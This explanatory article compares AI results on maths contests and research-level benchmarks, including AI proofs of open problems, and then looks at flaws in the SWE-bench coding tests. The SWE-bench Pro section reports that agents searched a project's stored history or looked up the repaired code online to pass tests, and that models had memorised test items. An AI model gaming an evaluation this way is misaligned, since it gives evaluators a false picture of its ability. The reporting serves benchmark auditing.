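The time limit was severe. Five people working for four and a half hours have 22.5 hours between them, or about 17 minutes of one person's time for each of the 79 problems, some of which had taken specialists a day to write. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the test had even more of the time pressure typical of contests than the IMO does.

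Still, the experiment does not prove that the time limit held the researchers back. There was only one team of researchers, and it may have been less motivated or less practised at working together. Conditions also varied between sessions, and people seemed more engaged when they shared a room. A better test would give the same teams a week. If the researchers then overtook the students, the time limit was probably the cause; otherwise, the students might be better at this kind of problem.

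The problems also favoured the students. An AI classifier labelled 77 of the 340 Challenge problems as olympiad-style and another 69 as standard undergraduate mathematics, so about 43% of the set required no graduate-level material. Most of the 79 problems in the experiment came from outside the Challenge set.

The computer science team's result suggests that olympiad experience was not enough either. Its members had a contest background similar to that of the best team but had stopped studying pure mathematics after school. The problems seem to have favored people with both contest skill and a few years of university mathematics.

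Language models have read far more mathematics than any student and can work through dozens of problems without getting tired. Son and colleagues noticed that people tended to skip long questions full of notation even when they were not especially hard, whereas models tried them all. FrontierMath and Riemann-Bench share Soohak's short answers and wide range of topics, so they probably favour models over human specialists in the same way. First Proof probably does so less, because referees judge whole proofs, but solvers are still given the exact statement to prove.

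### Do the same models lead on both kinds of test?

Soohak tested the same 11 models on its Challenge set and on Soohak-Mini, which consists mostly of olympiad-style problems. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89, much higher than the correlation between scores on Soohak-Mini and on the flawed problems.

| Model | Soohak-Mini | Soohak Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 26.4% |
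| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7% | 30.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 67.1% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.1% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5 | 63.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.9% | 5.7% |

Contest-style scores roughly predicted how models ranked on harder mathematics, but models with nearly equal scores could differ a good deal there. Grok 4.1 Fast was within two points of GPT-5 on Soohak-Mini, the easier set, but eight points behind it on the harder Challenge set. GLM-5 did better than Gemini 3 Flash on Soohak-Mini and clearly worse on the Challenge set.

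Son and colleagues added problems submitted directly to them to the Challenge set only if several large open models had failed to solve them. Two of those models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, are also in the table, so their Challenge scores are lower than they would be if the problems had been chosen without this filter. Leaving them out only changes the correlation from 0.89 to 0.88. The overlap in content matters more, because both sets contain olympiad-style and undergraduate problems, so 0.89 probably overstates the link between contests and research-level mathematics.

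### How far research tests lagged behind contests

The dates when AI first reached a given score give a rough idea of the delay. The table uses thresholds of 80% and 95% and counts all AI systems, including those the public couldn't use.

| Test | Kind | First reached 80% | First reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Contest | By April 2025 | By April 2025 |
| IMO | Contest | July 2025 | July 2026 |
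| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level, short answers | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |
| First Proof | Research-level, refereed proofs | October 2026 | Not by October 2026 |
| TCS-Bench | Research-level, AI-graded proofs | Not in first results, 2026 (best 71%) | Not in first results |
| RealMath | Research-level, short answers | Not in first results, 2025 (best 49%) | Not in first results |
| Riemann-Bench | Research-level, short answers | Not by April 2026 (best 6%) | Not by April 2026 |

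Models reached 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4 about a year after they reached it on the IMO, and they reached 80% on First Proof 15 months after the IMO. They reached 95% on Tier 4 only two months after the IMO, but 17 months after the AIME. The lag therefore depends on which contest and which score are used.

These percentages measure different things. A score of 80% at the IMO means nearly complete proofs for five of the six problems, while 80% on Tier 4 means correct final answers to 80% of the problems. The dates also depend on when the tests were made. The third batch of First Proof did not exist before October 2026, but an earlier system might have done well on it.

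Even so, the delay was shorter than predicted. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) noted that AI had gone from olympiad gold in mid-2025 to helping solve dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. When models first won gold, many people correctly pointed out that research was much harder, but this turned out to be a poor guide to how long the gap would last.

### Did contest skill carry over, or did developers train for both?

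The delay may have been short because contests and research require much the same skill at finding ideas and checking arguments, so a model that improves at one improves at the other. Developers may also have trained their models on research-level mathematics, in which case both scores would have risen together without the contest gains causing the research-level gains.

Some evidence for a shared ability comes from giving the same model more computation, which leaves its training unchanged. Son and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B three attempts at each problem. When they increased its reasoning effort and let it write five times as much, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 75% to 81% on Soohak-Mini and from 19% to 30% on the Challenge set. One would expect both to rise if the two kinds of problem draw on some of the same skills.

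But research-level problems also require knowledge that contest practice doesn't provide. The mathematicians who wrote Soohak problems found it easiest to stump models with mathematics that was missing from accessible papers or scattered across obscure ones. When they wrote new variations on olympiad problems, models often solved them quickly using more advanced mathematics. The model that invented a theorem on Riemann-Bench may also have lacked knowledge more than ingenuity.

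Developers had good reasons to train for research-level tests. Contest scores were approaching their maximum, and FrontierMath had become a prominent measure of progress. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions the model's FrontierMath score early on. This does not mean that OpenAI trained on the test's problems, and Astra's seven correct proofs in First Proof show that it can solve unpublished problems. But a developer can train a model on thousands of similar problems without using any from the test.

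Differences between companies' models also suggest that training choices matter. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into indexes of ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If a single general ability determined both scores, the same model should lead on both indexes. However, this comparison is between mathematics and software, so it cannot show whether contest and research-level mathematics depend on different training.

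Both explanations are probably partly right. A high contest score shows that a model can find and check short arguments, which research-level problems also require. Results from the same period suggest that wide knowledge and longer reasoning supplied much of what else those problems require. The dates and rankings cannot show how much contest training contributed, because the leading developers changed their models' size, data and training methods at the same time. Measuring that contribution requires training a model on contest problems alone and then testing it on something else.

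## What have AI results on open problems shown about research ability?

The setters of most research-level tests already know the answers, so a high score does not show that AI can find something nobody knows. In 2026, AI systems repeatedly found results that nobody had known. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The claim that AI's contest skill would not carry over to research was therefore wrong about finding proofs. It may still be right about other parts of research, because people chose almost all the questions and have done most of the explaining.

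Some of the work on an open problem resembles a contest. Someone looks for a proof of a precise statement, or a counterexample to it, and the result can be checked decisively. The rest of the work includes choosing the question, building any theory it needs, judging whether the answer is interesting and explaining it to others.

### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). With GPT-5's help, mathematicians found that ten problems the site had not marked as solved already had published solutions.

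In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several more Erdős problems. Shurui Liu, a Stanford mathematician who builds AI agents for writing proofs, reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that one of them, Problem 397, had already appeared on the 2012 exam that selects China's IMO team. Solving it was therefore evidence of contest skill. Others, such as Problem 728, were open, but they were minor and were solved with known methods.

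Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia then went through 700 problems marked as open. According to *From Solvers to Research*, it resolved 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding existing solutions in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the split as four and nine. By either count, most of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, and the agent found apparently new solutions to fewer than 1% of the 700 problems.

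*From Solvers to Research* also tabulates AI results on Erdős problems in which people played no significant part. The lower of its two counts is 118. Comparable work was known beforehand for 37 of these and was found afterwards for another 24. The remaining 57, about half, have no known precedent.

Bloom used to criticise people for treating his website as a test of AI, because the problems vary widely in difficulty and many had been forgotten. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked 68 problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on a budget of $300 per problem. In further attempts with larger budgets, Adamczewski and Bloom raised the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

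One of the five is Problem 1, a 1931 problem that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if n is large enough.

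Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved, but in none of its 172 attempts at 56 others. The first success rate is slightly inflated because it covers only problems with at least one success. Still, we would expect this contrast if a few problems were within the model's reach and most were not. If so, repeated attempts add little on open problems, although they work very well in contests.

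### Counting the failures

FrontierMath Erdős is unusual in reporting every problem attempted. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier study by Tsoukalas and colleagues that ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in the formal language Lean. Liu reports that OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 came from about 4,000 attempted problems.

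| Attempts | Number attempted | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, problems marked open | 700 | 4 or 5 with new solutions | Under 1% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, formal statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results | About 9%, if all are correct |

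Bloom's 68 problems are much harder than the average Erdős problem, so the rates do not measure progress. The last row is also provisional, because about half of OpenAI's manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, the company withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen. A checking agent that Liu describes found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints in one test, though a mistake in a manuscript does not always invalidate the theorem.

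Published papers suggest a much higher success rate, but people mostly write papers about attempts that worked. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI use in mathematics preprints, found 717 records of open problems, of which only 103 were still open and 93 partly resolved, implying a success rate of around 70%. Human mathematicians also publish mostly their successes, and nobody counts their failures, so a rate of 3% or 9% cannot show whether AI is better or worse than they are.

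### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. With spacing 1/5, it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanting neighbours to the four straight ones. Better-chosen spacings give more neighbours, but their number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

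In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + δ) such pairs. The construction comes from algebraic number theory. It uses number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with numbers such as √2, and a type of argument that Golod and Shafarevich introduced in the 1960s. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote an explanation of it. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

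Mathematicians had written many papers about this problem, unlike the obscure Erdős problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom call its solution a "watershed moment". Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the solution worthy of a top journal because its method is so novel.

The problem was stated as precisely as any olympiad problem, but the model had less guidance than a contestant. Nobody could tell it which answer was right, and the published conjecture suggested the wrong one. There was also no fixed syllabus to suggest that a question about points in the plane needed number fields. However, the model did not have to develop the theory of number fields itself. Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, observed that it "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", although he thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself.

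### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying them. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be undone by subtracting x² from the second number. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches space near each point. If it is not zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then a single polynomial map undoes it completely.

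In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a degree-7 map in three variables with a constant determinant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample by computing the Jacobian determinant and substituting the points. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it within a day using the proof assistant Isabelle. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, notes that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

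Tao's explanation for mathematicians, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), remarks that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. A rough count supports the second point. A polynomial of degree at most 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients, and the map consists of three such polynomials. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

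This case is the closest of the four to a contest problem. The problem was stated precisely, the answer fits in a few lines, and checking it took hours at most. The case also shows that these features have little to do with importance, since Liu says experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If he was right, a known formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a given size has the best possible bound on its error. For very large numbers, roughly the first half of the estimate's digits would be correct.

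Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for months. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Torres summarises a comparison between this repeated work under expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine also concludes that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

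He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note instead of a paper. The note does not make sense to experts in the field, one of whom told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Mathematicians accept the proof because of the checks on the code. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what volunteers established within a day:

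- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

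Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, documents his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the theorems rely on.

### Can AI only find short arguments?

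The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can find clever short arguments but cannot sustain long ones. Paparas and colleagues had suggested in their TCS-Bench paper that then-current models had fundamental limitations of this kind.

The figure of 17 million lines exaggerates the length of the argument. Alpöge has admitted his code is full of rubbish, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it the next day. The new version is less than half a percent of the original length but still far longer than any contest solution.

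The mathematics is also broad. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and other fields. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and the inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which the guide proves outright.

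Someone who holds that AI only finds short arguments could reply that Alpöge supplied the long plan and Claude filled in short steps. That reply depends on how much of the plan was his, and his remark about the finish line counts against it. They could also point out that Lean checks each step immediately, which turns a long proof into thousands of small problems, each with a decisive check. This probably explains part of the success. But contestants are given their problems, whereas here somebody had to work out which small statements would together prove the Riemann hypothesis.

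The earlier results made it reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that this objection fails here because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. He is right that nobody selected it afterwards from a long list of attempts, but this doesn't show that AI could now solve any other famous problem with a similar effort.

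### Posing questions and building theories

| Case | Who posed the question | Who found the answer | How it was confirmed | Who has explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 1 | Erdős | GPT-6 Astra | Lean | Bloom, informally |
| Unit distances | Erdős | OpenAI's model | Nine mathematicians | The same nine |
| Jacobian conjecture | Mathematicians, in 1939 | Claude Fable 5 and Alpöge | Isabelle and Lean | Tao |
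| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Claude and Alpöge | Lean and independent checkers | Nobody fully yet |

In all four cases, people had posed the question decades earlier and, given its history, already thought it worth answering. Many mathematicians therefore conclude that problem solving has carried over from contests to research, while other abilities remain largely untested. Liu divides research into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. The agents in Liu's notes are designed only for problem solving and verification.

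Adamczewski and Bloom likewise stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. The Riemann proof complicates this division, because a proof that long must contain many lemmas that somebody had to think of. Still, finding a lemma is easier to judge than choosing a goal, because a lemma can be judged by whether it helps reach a goal that is already fixed.

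Other evidence suggests that the distinction is fading. In August 2026 a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as it had been asked to do, but found a major improvement on older results about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic calls this an "unintended byproduct" of the request. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), took it as a sign that AI can do interesting research and not just solve the problems people give it.

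This is the best example so far of a model finding a worthwhile result that nobody had asked for, but it is only one example, and people had directed the model to the zeta function. To test whether a model chooses good questions, researchers would have to let it pick its own topics and wait for other mathematicians to judge them, which could take years.

People have been poor judges of when a proof requires new theory. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that already yields most of its consequences. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it instead revealed hidden connections between old ones and relied in part on techniques that two living number theorists had pioneered. AI may therefore get further than expected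 by combining existing theories, without building new ones.

Tao had made a similar prediction about the full hypothesis in March, saying that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

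Solving an open problem correctly does not always develop new mathematics. Tao (2026) argued in a post about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A solution would make little difference to weather forecasts, and much of the problem's value lies in the mathematics that people develop while working on it.

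None of these results isolates how much contest skill contributed, since some of the systems also had large budgets or an expert guiding them. But the results do show that a system that performs well in contests can also solve some open problems.

### When a proof no longer shows understanding

Mathematicians could once assume that someone who had proved a hard theorem understood it. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, describes a view now common among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal of human understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for good explanations as well as for proofs.

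STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. The conference makes submissions public under their authors' names and requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

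The video requirement suggests that a correct proof no longer guarantees that its authors understand it. According to Quanta Magazine, a new preprint server called Hexagon asks contributors directly how much of the text they understand. These rules concern the understanding of people who use AI and do not show whether the models understand anything.

Formal checking does not ensure that people can understand a proof. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, both as a written argument and in Lean. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean version did not correspond to the written one. A reader could therefore study the written argument closely and learn little about why the verified proof works.

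Employers face the same problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

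## What does work on a real codebase demand that contest code does not?

A contest programmer writes one new program from a complete description, whereas a programmer working on an existing codebase can cause one fault by fixing another. AI companies measure this second kind of work with repository-level tasks from real projects. But test builders choose bug reports that are clear and come with automatic checks, so these tasks resemble contest problems more than most engineering does.

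### One bug report, from complaint to accepted fix

Django is a popular Python framework for building websites. One of its bug reports, titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None", became an item in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known repository-level test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the accepted fix.

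The title names the function at fault, so a developer can find it with a simple search. Other reports describe only what the user saw, and the developer has to trace it back to the code. This function checks a login in four steps:

1. It receives a username and a password, and possibly other details.
2. If there is no username, it looks for whatever the site uses instead, such as an email address.
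3. It looks for that user in the database.
4. If the user exists, it checks the password and whether the account may log in.

If there is still no username after step 2, the function searches the database for a user without a name, which wastes time. A developer can reproduce the fault by calling the function without a username and counting the database queries, which should be zero if the function works correctly.

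The fix adds two lines between steps 2 and 3: `if username is None or password is None: return`. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2 remembered this fix, the model produced the right two lines but put them before step 2. That position matters on a site where people log in by email, because other code may call the function with an email address and no username. The misplaced lines would reject that login before the function checked the address, so they would fix the original problem but break a login that used to work.

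A developer fixing a fault runs the project's existing tests as well as a new one for that fault. The new test is added to the project, so even a two-line fix usually changes more than one file. Other changes are much larger. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 multi-file tasks in which the median solution changes 471 lines. Finally, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the change and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

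### The skills that only one of them needs

A contest problem states the exact form of the input and output, the size of the largest input, and the limits on time and memory. The contestant can use these limits to rule out slow methods. If a road network can have 200,000 towns, comparing every pair takes about 20 billion steps, which is too many for a time limit of a few seconds. The solution is a single new file that no other code depends on.

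Changes to a real project often require skills that contests leave out:

- finding the relevant code among files that other people wrote
- reproducing a fault from a user's description
- working out what else depends on the code
- reusing what the project already has and following its conventions
- writing tests that would catch the fault if it came back

Contests, in turn, require skills that the Django fix did not:

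- inventing a method that is fast enough for the largest inputs
- making sure that a new algorithm is right in every case, without seeing the judge's tests
- doing both against the clock

Contest code and work on a real codebase both reward careful reading and attention to unusual cases. Coding agents seem to have more trouble with what nobody has written down. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience with its own agent, models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change.

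### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test item

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. It pairs changes that maintainers merged with the bug reports that prompted them, and includes only changes that also modified the project's tests.

The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix. It has to submit a patch, a list of changes to the code, and it cannot see the tests that will judge it. There are two sets:

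- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** already pass and should still do so afterwards.

A patch counts only if it passes every test in both sets. In the Django example, a fail-to-pass test could check that a call without a username makes no database query, and a pass-to-pass test could check that logging in by email still works.

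Some of the original items were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three people looking at each. The 500 that survived make up SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that most of these are small repairs:

| Estimated time for an engineer who knows the code | Share of items | Average lines changed |
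|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Three items | Not given |

The estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked engineers to fix four of the items in the shortest category, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

About 87% of the test's items are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. Brand and Denain conclude that the test measures whether a system can navigate a Python project and fix small, well-described bugs. This work is useful and closer to a programmer's job than a contest is, but the test leaves out designing software and adding large features.

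### Unfair tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the record was 80.9%. It had reviewed the 138 items that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each item, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 items, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One is a bug report requesting that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The accepted solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name isn't in the report, so a solution that draws correct diagrams fails if its author chose a different one.

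In another 26 items, the tests checked for things the report had not asked for. For example, one item describes only one fault in the algebra library SymPy, but its tests cover three because a single change fixed them all. The remaining seven items had other problems.

The 82 flawed items make up 16% of the test. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of items were faulty, after closely examining 40 that every leading system had failed. If none of the 82 items could be solved fairly, the highest score a system could fairly earn would be about 84%, only slightly above the record.

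GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the report did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI also found that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one item's description and fix in detail when given only the item's reference number. OpenAI probed three models this way, each from a different company, and all had memorised at least some items.

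*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) measured how much this familiarity helps. It disguised the projects without changing how the software behaves, by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it. A Django component called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The share of items that each of the four tested models solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points when the projects were disguised.

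To check whether the disguise simply made the code harder to understand, Chen and colleagues applied it to newer bug reports, written after the models' release. The success rate did not change, although the models needed more steps. So the lost points probably reflect familiarity with the original items. People also work faster in a codebase they know, but a model's memory of Django will not help a company whose code has never been public.

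### Ties at the top of the leaderboard

SWE-bench Verified also no longer separates the leading entries on its public leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top two entries in July 2026 had each solved 396 of the 500 items. They had 378 solved items in common, and each had solved 18 that the other had not. Both had failed the remaining 86.

Only the items on which two systems differ help show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of the 36 would be like a fair coin toss. One system would have to win at least 25 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a lead of 14 items, or 2.8 percentage points.

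Neighbouring entries on the Verified leaderboard are usually one item apart. Liu and colleagues compared the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top thirty and found no significant differences. Using the same method on the full set of 2,294 items, where scores were more spread out, they found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The top systems on Verified may not be equal, but their scores are too close to rank them.

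Each entry also combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 items. That range of 30 percentage points is more than three times the spread among the top thirty entries. Different teams built the scaffolds at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the whole range, but a score on this leaderboard clearly depends on more than the model.

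### The replacement had similar faults

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test from Scale AI, instead. Its 731 public tasks cover four programming languages and are longer than those in Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

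After an automatic filter picked out tasks for review, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

A system that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. The record is 80.3%, so a model passed roughly a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it or found it.

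Models can find a solution in a project's stored history, which may include the later fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched this history or looked up the repaired code online. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant websites before running its own tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

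### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Even a fair test checks only what the code does. METR therefore asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and published the results in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR used this figure as a baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

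After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They objected to patches that were poorly styled or ignored conventions, that damaged other parts of the code and, in some cases, that did not fix the fault.

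METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after review. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

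An earlier METR study covered 18 much larger tasks, with changes averaging more than 500 lines compared with about 17 here. METR staff reviewed one model's work, and its success rate also fell substantially when they judged the whole result instead of relying on the tests alone. The two studies differ too much to show whether the gap grows with the size of the task.

### Newer tests of whole changes and whole programs

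Cognition designed FrontierCode to test whether maintainers would accept a change to their project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers listed the faults that would make them reject a change outright. A patch with any of these faults scores 0, however well it does on the rest of the rubric.

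FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some of them test thoroughness. For example, a bug report may describe a fault in one place when similar code nearby has the same fault, and a thorough developer fixes both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
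| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The two leading models lost 9 to 11 points on the new version, and the other six lost 19 to 27. So models that look similar on moderately hard tasks can differ greatly on larger ones.

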